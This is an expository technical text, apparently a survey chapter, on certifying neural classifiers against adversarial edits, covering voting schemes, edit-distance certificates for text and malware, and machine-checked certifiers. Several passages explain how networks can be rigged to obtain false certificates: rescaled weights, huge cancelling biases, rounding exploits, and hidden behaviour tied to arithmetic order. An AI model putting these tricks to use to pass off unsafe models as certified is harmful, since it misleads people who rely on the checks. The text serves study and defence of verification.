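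For a 28 × 28 image with 45 visible pixels, changing one pixel gives Δ = 0.06. Changing eight gives Δ = 0.38, so the winner needs more than 88% of the vote. Changing twelve gives Δ = 0.51, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. Showing fewer pixels would reduce Δ but make the images harder to classify.

*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) slightly improves this condition and proves that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone. The improvement comes from rounding, since every exact vote share is a multiple of 1/C(d, k). In the example, there are more than 10⁷⁰ ways to choose the visible pixels, so rounding makes practically no difference. Levine and Feizi's original condition was therefore almost as good as possible.

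Jia and colleagues also certified that the correct class stays among the three with the most votes. This is easier because an attacker has to raise three competitors above the correct class and divide the affected votes among them. With 1,000 visible pixels out of about 50,000, they certified this for 69.2% of ImageNet test images against any five changed pixels. Converting an L2 certificate gave only 9.0%.

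Ablation doesn't solve the problem with sparse data. On the Cora-ML attributes, Bojchevski and colleagues found that ablation certified an average of 2.01 changes, about the same as flipping with equal probabilities.

### One vote per block

Voting can also work without randomness. Divide the positions into blocks that do not overlap, and let each voter see only one block. A changed position affects one voter, so at worst it turns one vote for A into a vote for B and narrows the gap between them by two. If A has n_A votes and every other class has at most n_B, A still wins after any ρ changes with

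2ρ < n_A − n_B.

For example, a 28 × 28 image contains 49 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. If A gets 35 votes, B gets 10 and the other classes share 4, the gap is 25 and the radius is 12. After twelve pixel changes, A still leads B by at least 23 votes to 22. The certificate holds with certainty and takes only 49 small classifications. The three-fold repetition code works the same way, with three votes that each depend on one bit.

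Random ablation with 16 visible pixels gives a similar guarantee, because each pixel appears in 1/49 of the copies on average. Twelve changed pixels can affect 24.5% of the votes with blocks, but 22% with ablation because several changes often fall within the same copy. Each ablated copy also includes pixels from all over the image, but the method needs thousands of votes and leaves a small chance of error.

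Blocks are better against changes that are close together. A 5 × 5 square overlaps at most four of the 4 × 4 blocks, so the voters in the example also tolerate any change to the 25 pixels in such a square.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) report in *RS-Del* that Saha and colleagues applied block voting to malware detectors. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks change more than one patch of a file. Insertions are also a problem for fixed blocks, because adding one byte near the start of a file pushes a byte across every later block boundary and could change almost every vote.

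### Edit distance

Inserting one word into a text can also produce a large Hamming distance. Putting "really" in front of "the plot is thin but fun" moves every original word one place to the right. If we add a blank to the end of the original so that both versions have seven positions, all seven differ, and the Hamming distance is 7.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. This version is also known as Levenshtein distance. It can be computed recursively. If both sequences start with the same symbol, the algorithm removes that symbol from both without counting an edit. Otherwise, it tries deleting the first symbol, inserting one or substituting one, counts one edit, and continues with whichever choice leads to the smallest total. If one sequence is empty, the distance is the length of the other.

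*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that Levenshtein distance is a metric, so the lemma for moving certificates to nearby inputs also works for text. For sequences of equal length, edit distance is never larger than Hamming distance, because substitutions alone can fix every mismatch. An edit-distance certificate of radius r therefore also covers up to r substitutions.

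### Random deletion

RS-Del, the method of Huang and colleagues, deletes each symbol with probability p and classifies what remains. Although the noise only deletes symbols, the certificate also covers insertions and substitutions, because deletions can remove the differences between two sequences.

If the attacker substitutes r symbols, the noise deletes all of them with probability p^r, leaving the same text as it would without the attack. A's vote share can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. If the attacker inserts r symbols instead, the noise deletes all of them with probability p^r, so A keeps a vote share of at least p^r · pA.

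For a mixture of edits, Huang and colleagues compare the two sequences through their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that deletions can produce from both. They pair the deletions that leave the same part of it. Substitutions turn out to be the worst case for the certificate, so the radius for any mixture is the largest whole number r with

pA − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2.

A Neyman–Pearson proof could give a larger radius, but it would need the exact probability of every shortened text. Many different deletions can leave the same text, which makes these probabilities hard to handle.

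Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, treating each byte as a symbol. Without smoothing, their network classified 98.9% of one set of Windows files correctly. The last column gives the radius for a perfectly unanimous vote:

| Deletion probability | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
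| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The network remains accurate when each byte is deleted with probability 99.5%, which leaves only about one byte in 200. At that deletion probability, certified accuracy was 91% for 128 edited bytes. The median certified radius is nearly always the largest possible, so the deletion probability limits the certificates more than disagreement among the votes does.

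How much protection a 128-byte radius gives depends on the attack. Many industry detection rules look for short patterns, and 83% of the matches in one rule set depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But the median radius of 137 bytes was only 0.06% of the file size. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks, and four made many more edits than the certificates cover. RS-Del still had the lowest attack success rate of the tested models for four of the six attacks.

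Attackers rarely want a harmless file to look malicious, so a detector can give up robustness for harmless files to gain it for malicious ones. Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed to flag a file, which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. The radius formula implies that such a detector flags a file when as few as about 5% of its shortened copies look malicious, and that a harmless file has a radius of about ten bytes at most.

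RS-Del also had higher certified accuracy than random ablation at every radius when both removed the same share of bytes, even though ablation's certificate covers only substitutions. The two certificate formulas are almost the same for substitutions, so the base classifier is probably more accurate on shortened files than on files full of gaps.

The same group then applied random deletion to text classification in CERT-ED and found that longer texts tolerate more deletion. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the deletion probability depend on the length of the text. This complicates the proof, because inserting or deleting a symbol in the text changes its length and so changes the deletion probability. The likelihood ratio for a pair of matching outcomes now varies with the number of symbols that remain. AdaptDel sorts the outcomes by this number and constructs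 the worst case greedily, much as Lee and colleagues do.

In tests on four text tasks, AdaptDel increased the number of texts in the median certified ball by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only about five more edits, because each extra edit multiplies the number of texts by millions.

### A Lipschitz bound for edits

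A Lipschitz constant can also give a certificate for edit distance, without sampling. In the simplest case, a classifier gives each character a score between −1 and 1 and classifies the text by the sign of the sum. Inserting or deleting a character changes the sum by at most 1, and substituting one changes it by at most 2. If the sum is 7, three edits can lower it by at most 6, so they cannot change the answer.

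Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, extended this idea to convolutional networks that read text character by character. Inside such a network, the text becomes a sequence of vectors, so edit distance no longer applies directly. They use ERP distance instead, in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and substituting one vector for another costs the distance between them. The bound has three parts:

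- The network first turns each character into a vector. One edit costs at most M, which is the largest length of any character's vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
- A convolution with a window of q characters multiplies each vector by q different matrices. It therefore increases distances by at most the sum of the q matrix norms.
- The network adds up the resulting vectors and applies the final weights. For any two classes, the dual norm of the difference between their weights limits how much the margin can change.

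One edit can change the margin by at most G, the product of these bounds. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down.

As with images, ordinary training gives a bound too large to be useful. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, one network had 86% accuracy but a bound of 450, and none of its answers had a certificate. Dividing each layer by its own constant during training reduced the bound to 1, but accuracy fell to 66% and certified accuracy was 11%. Always choosing the more common label would have given 56% accuracy.

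The next table shows the main results, in percent. For one edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could test every possible change (up to about 86,000 for an AG News text), so the one-edit robustness figures are exact. For two edits, they could compare only against an attack. The Fake-News figures come from 50 texts.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust to one edit | Certified for one edit | Accuracy under attack, two edits | Certified for two edits |
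|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| IMDB (longer reviews) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |

The method took about a hundredth of a second per text, while testing every possible single edit took between two seconds and twenty minutes. But on every dataset except Fake-News, it certified at most 63% of the texts that were robust to one edit. All the networks had only one convolutional layer.

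Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe three main obstacles to using this method for transformers. Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Most transformers also group characters into tokens, so one changed character can change several tokens. Transformers that read single characters do poorly on tasks such as classifying film reviews.

### Large language models

Voting avoids all three obstacles because it needs only the model's answers, so the model can keep its standard attention and its tokens. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, used this approach with ChatGPT-3.5, whose weights are not public. Their method is a variant of random ablation:

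1. A language model ranks the words in the input by importance, and the program drops the least important ones.
2. The program hides a random selection of the remaining words and fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, mainly from WordNet, a dictionary of related words.
3. After making 1,000 such versions, it groups them by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. ChatGPT-3.5 answers each version, and the most common answer wins.

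Wang and colleagues compared CluCERT with RanMASK, which leaves the gaps unfilled, and SelfDenoise, which asks a language model to fill them. These are the average radii, measured in substituted words:

| Task | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News (topics) | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

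CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, mainly because it doesn't need a language model to fill the gaps. CluCERT can still take up to 1,000 queries to certify one input.

These radii are not strict guarantees. They count changes to the shortened text, but a changed word in the full text could also affect which words the first step keeps. The proof uses the ablation lemma with an extra factor γ, so vote shares can change by at most γΔ. Here γ is the largest probability that the model's answer changes when at least one substituted word is visible. In the worst case γ is 1, but Wang and colleagues set it to the winner's vote share, assuming that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether a substituted word is visible. An attacker would choose words that matter to the answer, so the assumption fails in the cases that a certificate should cover. Using the vote share instead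 of 1 also makes the radius larger. With two possible answers and a vote share of 80%, the condition allows Δ to reach 0.375 instead of 0.3.

The way CluCERT makes and selects its versions causes two more problems. First, the lemma concerns a class's share of all the versions, but the program counts votes only in the largest group. Khilji and colleagues showed that discarding votes in this way can produce false certificates under Gaussian noise. Second, the proof assumes that the program fills each gap without using the hidden word, but choosing a synonym requires knowing that word.

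Even a strict version would cover only substitutions, since inserting or deleting a word shifts the position of every word after it. Some earlier methods for text also restrict the substitutions. SAFER, for example, allows only synonyms, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Voting also requires answers that the program can count. Wang and colleagues told the model to reply with only a label or a final number. Longer replies to the same question are rarely identical, so a certifier would first have to decide which replies give the same answer.

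## Machine-checked proofs and floating-point arithmetic

A sound certification method can still issue wrong certificates. The program may contain a bug, like the one that led auto_LiRPA to certify images with known adversarial examples. Computers also round most of the numbers they calculate, while the method's soundness proof assumes exact real numbers. Several teams have therefore written computer-checked proofs about the certifying programs or the arithmetic they use.

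A proof assistant accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from definitions, earlier results and axioms (statements accepted without proof). In widely used proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle, a small core program called the kernel checks the steps, so nobody has to trust the person or program that wrote the proof. Dafny is instead a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes down what each function requires and guarantees, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code always meets the guarantee. With any of these tools, people still have to check that the theorem states the intended property and that its axioms are true.

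A Lipschitz certifier for L2 distance relies on only a few lemmas from the margin theorem: the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (Hölder's inequality for L2), the spectral norm's bound on how much a matrix can stretch a vector, the fact that ReLU never increases distances, and the rule for multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers. Each can be proved by hand in a few lines. Most mistakes occur when the code estimates spectral norms, handles ties or rounds results.

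### Three flaws in GloRo's code

GloRo, the training method of Leino and colleagues, comes with a program that uses the margin theorem to certify answers. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws that make this program issue false certificates.

The most damaging flaw affects networks with small weights. GloRo estimates each layer's spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose, then rescaling the result to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before it divides. If the weights are small, the true length can be far below 10⁻⁹, so the rescaled vector is too short and the estimated norm is too small. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the code returned about 0.0000094 instead of the true norm, 0.00001.

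To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network that was 98.45% accurate but not robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, so the network still computes the same scores, but GloRo's estimate of its Lipschitz constant became far too small. GloRo's code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, compared with 63% for Leino and colleagues' robust network. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could publish such a network online, and anyone who checked it with GloRo's code would believe it was robust.

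The second flaw is in how the code handles ties. When it looks for the winning class's strongest competitor, it leaves out every class whose score equals the winner's, instead of only the winner. If all the scores are equal, no competitor remains, and the code certifies the answer at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to find an input for which every score is zero. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so it isn't robust at any radius.

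The third flaw comes from rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest the number format can represent at full precision, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 and certifies everything. The first two flaws are programming errors, which Tobler and colleagues reported to the developers. None of the three contradicts the margin theorem.

### A certifier verified in Dafny

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier and verified its code in Dafny. They note that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. A Lipschitz certifier is a good candidate for verification because it is short, and because one proof covers the program and does not grow with each network.

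The certifier works in two stages. It first computes a table of margin constants for the network, one for each pair of classes. Each constant limits how much the difference between the two scores can change per unit of L2 distance. It then takes a list of scores s and a radius ε, and either certifies the answer or refuses. If it certifies, Dafny has proved that

for every network N for which the table is valid, every input x with N(x) = s, and every x′ with L2(x − x′) ≤ ε, the networks' scores N(x′) and s have the same top class.

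The second stage uses the image's scores, not the image itself. For each competing class, it multiplies the margin constant by ε and does not certify the prediction if the product is at least as large as the margin. It therefore never certifies a prediction when the top scores are tied, even at radius 0.

Three lemmas show that the margin constants are valid:

1. **A single row.** The spectral norm of a matrix with one row is at most the L2 length of that row. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
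2. **The last layer.** Subtract one class's row of weights in the last matrix from another's. The spectral norm of the difference is a valid margin constant for a network that consists of the last layer alone.
3. **One more layer.** If K is a valid margin constant for the later layers, and the layer before them has a spectral norm of at most a, then aK is valid for the longer network.

The program starts with the last layer and works back towards the input, multiplying by one norm at a time. The first two lemmas show that the starting number is valid, and the third shows that every multiplication keeps it valid.

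For example, the two-layer network used earlier to show how loose the product bound can be multiplies the inputs by 3 and 1 in its first layer, then multiplies the results by 1 and 3 in its second. The rows of the last matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 3), and their difference, (1, −3), has length 3.16. Multiplying this length by the first layer's norm of 3 gives a margin constant of 9.49. At the input with margin 1.5, the certified radius is 1.5/9.49 = 0.158. This is larger than the 0.118 from the general margin theorem with the product bound, because the last step uses the two classes' actual weights, but it is still less than half the true radius of 0.354.

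Tobler and colleagues checked their proof in Dafny, but they assume the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two facts about spectral norms as axioms, which Dafny does not check. All three are textbook theorems, so the main risk is that one is stated incorrectly. They also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, and their proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases (constants added to each neuron's input).

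### Spectral norms from above and below

GloRo estimates norms by power iteration, which would be unsuitable even without the bug because it approaches the norm from below. Power iteration searches for the vector that a matrix M stretches most, and returns how much M stretches the best vector found. If the starting vector is perpendicular to the most-stretched direction, the method may never find that direction.

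Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead, which approaches the norm from above. It relies on the two facts about spectral norms that they assume:

- The spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of the spectral norm of M.
- The spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries.

The method replaces M by MᵀM, n times in a row. The final matrix has the original spectral norm raised to the power 2ⁿ. Its Frobenius norm is at least that large, so taking n square roots of the Frobenius norm gives an upper bound on the original spectral norm. Here are both methods for the first layer of the small network, whose norm is 3, with power iteration starting from (1, 1):

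| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.0001 |

The square roots also shrink the error. For a 128 × 128 matrix, the Frobenius norm is at most √128, or 11.3, times the spectral norm. After 11 steps, this factor is at most the 2,048th root of 11.3, or 1.0012, so the bound is at most 0.12% too large.

The entries would soon become enormous, so the program rescales the matrix at every step and cuts each entry to 16 decimal places. It bounds the error from cutting and adds that bound to the result. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. The average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, so each new guess is at least √x. All other calculations use exact fractions, which prevents the third flaw in GloRo's code.

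### What verification cost

Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with GloRo's method and compared their certifier with GloRo's own code on the full test sets:

| Dataset | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, verified program | Certified accuracy, GloRo's code | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
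| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

After this one-off calculation, certifying an answer takes about 8 milliseconds. On MNIST, the program certified 95.74% of answers, whether right or wrong, and attacks failed on 97.46%, so at most 1.72% of images were robust but not certified.

The verified program certified almost as many images as GloRo's code did, so the sound norm bounds lowered certified accuracy very little. The restriction to simple networks lowered it much more. On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at the same radius, more than twice as high, but nobody has verified the code that certifies it.

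### Why a rounded network has no Lipschitz constant

The Dafny proof applies to a network that computes exactly, but networks in practice use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in the usual 32-bit format. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number the format can represent.

Suppose a program adds a million to x and then subtracts a million. In exact arithmetic it returns x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But near a million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so for small x the program can return only multiples of 1/16. For x = 1/32 it returns 0, and for the next larger 32-bit number it returns 1/16. The inputs differ by less than four billionths, so the output changes more than ten million times as much as the input.

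Neural networks have the same problem. Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are, so the rounded network isn't a Lipschitz function. A computer has only finitely many possible inputs, so a finite Lipschitz constant technically exists, but it would be far too large to certify anything.

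Lipschitz certificates can be wrong in practice because of rounding errors. The constants usually overestimate how fast the margin can fall, but this slack does not always absorb the errors. Murray, who had worked on the Dafny certifier, found counterexamples for all three of its networks. He moved from a test image to a point across the decision boundary, then searched along the line between them for a certified input with a differently classified input inside its certified ball. He stopped after finding 30 such pairs for each network and confirmed every pair in exact arithmetic.

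The certified radii in these pairs were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. They depend on the number format, reaching 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic and staying below 10⁻¹⁴ in 64-bit arithmetic. At the radii in the table above, a search over ordinary image files found no false certificates for these networks. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are very small and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin.

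### False certificates at ordinary radii

An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and gave the output layer biases that subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel almost completely. Biases also don't affect the margin constants, because they drop out of the difference between two outputs. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers cause large rounding errors, as in the example with x. These errors don't cancel, and they were about a million times larger than before.

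The altered network looked normal, with 98.33% accuracy against the original's 98.40%. The verified certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these images, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. With somewhat larger biases, he refuted 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued). These counts are lower bounds because his search was incomplete. Both images in each pair were ordinary image files with whole-number brightness values, so accepting only such files would not prevent the attack.

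The Dafny proof is correct. It formally covers only networks without biases, but extending it to networks with biases would not help, because the theorem would still describe exact arithmetic. A certifier that analyzes the network in exact arithmetic cannot distinguish the altered network from the original, since their constants are identical and their margins are nearly identical.

### A check that allows for rounding

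Murray's solution is to keep the exact network's Lipschitz constant and bound the rounding errors separately. Let m be the margin that the running program computes at x, and K the margin constant. E₀ is a limit on the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₁ is a limit on that error anywhere in the ball. For any x′ in the ball:

1. The exact margin at x is at least m − E₀.
2. The exact margin at x′ is therefore at least m − E₀ − Kε, by the Lipschitz bound.
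3. The computed margin at x′ is therefore at least m − E₀ − Kε − E₁.

If the last number is positive for every competing class, the running program gives the same answer everywhere in the ball. For example, if m = 1.5 and Kε = 1.2, the certifier can accept rounding errors of up to 0.1 at each end, but not 0.2.

To compute E₀ and E₁, the certifier goes through the network layer by layer. It tracks a limit D on how far the computed values can be from the exact ones, and a limit r on the size of the exact values. Ignoring some small terms, each layer updates D to

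aD + b(r + β),

where a is slightly more than the layer's spectral norm, β stands for the size of its biases, and b is a small factor for the new rounding errors. The factor b grows with the number of values that each neuron adds up. The certifier also checks that no calculation can overflow, meaning exceed the largest number in the format, because the error formulas fail in that case.

In the altered networks, the huge biases make these limits so large that the certifier refuses every image. It also rejected all the other false certificates that Murray had found. In this table, the last column is for a mode that also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic on each image, which allows tighter limits on the errors:

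| Dataset | Certified accuracy, exact arithmetic assumed | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST (62 kinds of letters and digits) | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| HIGGS (particle physics data) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the large norm of its inputs relative to their radii, not from the size of the network, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, while Kε, the amount the check already subtracts, grows with the radius. The norm of a typical CIFAR-10 input is 207 times its radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST, so the average allowance for rounding on CIFAR-10 was slightly larger than the average Kε.

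Running the network itself in 64-bit arithmetic avoids the loss. The check then certified the same images as when it assumed exact arithmetic. It certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic, because a neuron with 3,072 inputs adds up so many rounded products that the worst-case error can exceed the values themselves.

Murray proved these results in Rocq, using ten axioms about spectral norms in addition to those of Rocq's standard library. The proof also covers a faster form of Gram iteration that uses 64-bit arithmetic and bounds the rounding errors. This form reduced the time needed to compute the CIFAR-10 constants from 19 hours to about 20 seconds. But the certifier Murray ran is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which nobody has verified. He checked that its exact-arithmetic part gives the same results as the Dafny program on the three original networks, and audited the rest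 by hand. In one respect this is a step back from the Dafny certifier, whose code is verified.

Murray used the AI systems Claude Code and ChatGPT to help develop the proofs and the Python program. Rocq checked every step of the proofs, so he had to audit only the definitions, axioms and main statements, but the Python program has no such safeguard.

The guarantee also depends on how the computer rounds. The pen-and-paper error bound holds for any order of addition, but the Rocq proof covers only one fixed order. The Rocq proof also assumes that the computer can represent extremely small numbers, whereas TensorFlow, a popular machine learning library, replaces them with zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Murray extended the theory to that case on paper but not in Rocq.

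### Rounding errors in other certifiers

Complete verifiers are more vulnerable to rounding errors than Lipschitz certifiers, because their analysis is exact and leaves no margin to absorb them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard searched for images at almost exactly the tested distance from the decision boundary. The verifier proved these images robust, but rounding in the network changed its classification of an image within that distance. Murray also describes work by Szász and colleagues, who built networks with a hidden behaviour that appears only when the computer adds numbers in a certain order or at a certain precision, so a certificate for one computer may be false on another.

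Most leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations. ERAN is an exception, and to Murray's knowledge it was the only other public verifier that handled rounding in networks of this size. He compared it with his own verifier, testing ERAN on L-infinity balls small enough to fit inside the L2 balls above, which made certification easier for ERAN. ERAN's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 3.00% when it accounted for 32-bit rounding, even though he deliberately undercounted some of its rounding errors. On MNIST it lost almost no accuracy. ERAN adds an error term for every product in its analysis, and these terms build up quickly in large networks.

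Randomized smoothing has a different weakness. Its proof assumes that a small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies. On a computer, the last digits of a noisy copy can reveal which input it came from. In a simplified case where the noise came only in multiples of 0.01, every noisy copy of 0.113 would end in 3 and every noisy copy of 0.114 would end in 4. A base classifier could use the last digit to give different answers for the two sets of copies, although the original inputs are almost equal.

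In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, Voráček and Hein (2023) exploited floating-point rounding to make smoothing certify a radius of 1.26 when an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8. They also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10 images. Taking more samples would not fix this, because the vote shares themselves break the assumption behind the proof. For images with whole brightness steps, they proposed a sound form of smoothing that is about as fast and gave very similar certificates on the classifiers they tested. The false certificates came from a classifier designed to exploit rounding, and ordinary classifiers seem to be affected much less.

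Rounding can also corrupt the certifier's last step, calculating the radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) found computed radii that were slightly larger than the exact ones, and adversarial examples in the gap between them. Calculating with exact fractions prevents this, as does interval arithmetic that rounds outwards.

### Untrusted solvers and checked certificates

Verifying a program as complex as α,β-CROWN would be a huge task. It is much easier to use a small, trusted program to check the proofs that such a program finds. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in Lean. It represents a neural network as a graph of operations, and uses the same graph to run the network, compute bounds and state theorems. This reduces the risk of proving something about one version of a network and running another, which can happen when people convert networks between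 file formats.

An outside solver supplies a certificate file with bounds for every operation in the network. A checker written in Lean recalculates the bounds one operation at a time and rejects the file if it contains a claim that the calculation doesn't support. For example, the file may list a ReLU neuron as always active, meaning that its output equals its input. The checker rejects this claim if the neuron's input can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, but accepts it if the solver has split the problem and the input in this part lies between 0 and 0.5. The solver's choices affect only how tight the bounds are, so the checker doesn't need information about how the solver produced them.

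TorchLean's *Verification*, a chapter of its manual, uses three words for the strength of a claim. "Proved" means that Lean has a theorem about an object defined in Lean. "Checked" means that Lean recalculated or validated a result from outside. "Assumed" means that the claim relies on something that nobody has proved in Lean. George and colleagues' main claims about robustness divide as follows:

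| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Proved | For supported operations, interval bounds contain the network's true values; if the winning score's lower bound exceeds every competitor's upper bound, the answer cannot change |
| Checked | The bounds in a particular certificate file follow from the network's operations |
| Assumed | Graphics processors and other hardware compute what the Lean definitions specify; conversion from other file formats preserves the network |

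The experiments so far are small. On 30 robustness problems for MNIST networks, Lean proved none with its own interval bounds and six with its linear bounds. An outside solver found bounds good enough for 13, but these count as checked only after Lean has recalculated them. In another test, a linear classifier labelled 349 of 360 images of 8 × 8 digits correctly, and Lean's checker certified 318 of the 360 at an L-infinity radius of 0.02. A simple formula gives the exact answer for linear classifiers, so this result shows that the process works but doesn't show whether it can handle hard problems.

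Even the six MNIST results aren't theorems in the strictest sense, because the checker ran them with the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot verify. TorchLean also has a bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit arithmetic. George and colleagues proved that its basic operations give the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as no number overflows or becomes undefined. However, calculating with this definition is extremely slow. One search for counterexamples to a neural controller took 1,212 seconds with it, compared with about 0.015 seconds in Python. It also remains an assumption that a particular processor matches the definition.

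In *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL*, Brucker and Stell (2023) defined feedforward networks in Isabelle and wrote a tool that imports networks trained in TensorFlow, so that users can prove properties of a particular network directly in Isabelle. Their main example classifies digits on a dot-matrix display. Isabelle checks the proof about the imported network, but users have to assume that this network behaves like the one TensorFlow runs. Each new network also needs its own proof, whereas the Dafny theorem applies to every network of the supported kind.

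### Concentration lemmas in Lean

Other Lean projects have proved general theorems about distance and randomness that apply well beyond neural networks. One is McDiarmid's inequality, which Sonoda and colleagues (2025) proved as part of *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*. Suppose that a function f takes d independent random values, and that changing any one of them changes f by at most c. Then

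P(f(X) − E[f(X)] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (dc²)),

where E[f(X)] is the average value of f. The condition on f means exactly that it has Lipschitz constant c in Hamming distance. If two inputs differ in k positions, changing one position at a time turns the first into the second and moves f by at most kc.

Gaussian Lipschitz concentration is the counterpart for L2 distance. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) proved it in *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*. If X consists of independent normal values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and f has Lipschitz constant K in L2 distance, then

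P(f(X) − E[f(X)] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2K²)).

The first bound depends on the number of values d. With d = 784 and c = 1, the probability that f exceeds its average by 56 or more is at most exp(−8), or about 0.03%. The second bound, for the Gaussian case, does not depend on the dimension. With K = 1, it gives the same limit on the probability that f exceeds its average by 4 or more.

Lean has checked that these conclusions follow from their conditions. To apply either theorem to a classifier, someone still has to prove a Lipschitz constant for its scores and justify the assumption that the input values are independent. That assumption fails for photographs, because neighbouring pixels depend on each other. Both theorems describe random inputs, so neither can certify a particular image. Concentration still limits how robust a classifier can be on typical inputs.

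## How high dimension limits robust balls

A random string of 784 fair bits contains 392 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 14. Only about 1% of strings have 425 or more ones, but flipping 33 zeros to ones turns an average string into one of them, and 65 such flips are enough for about 99% of all strings. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny. If a classifier on such a space gets more than a tiny fraction of inputs wrong, almost every input therefore lies close to an error.

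### Talagrand's lemma

Suppose that the d positions of an input vary independently, each with its own distribution. Let μ(S) be the probability that a random input lands in a set S, and let S_b be the set of inputs within Hamming distance b of S. A lemma that Mahloujifar and colleagues take from the mathematician Michel Talagrand gives

μ(S_b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/d) / μ(S).

The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality. Let f(x) be the Hamming distance from x to S, and let a be the average of f. Changing one position of x changes f by at most 1, so the probability that f is at least t above a is at most exp(−2t²/d). The same bound holds for the probability that f is at least t below a.

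1. Every input in S has f = 0, which is a below the average. So μ(S) ≤ exp(−2a²/d), which means that a is at most A = √(d · ln(1/μ(S)) / 2).
2. The share of inputs farther than A + t from S is therefore at most exp(−2t²/d).
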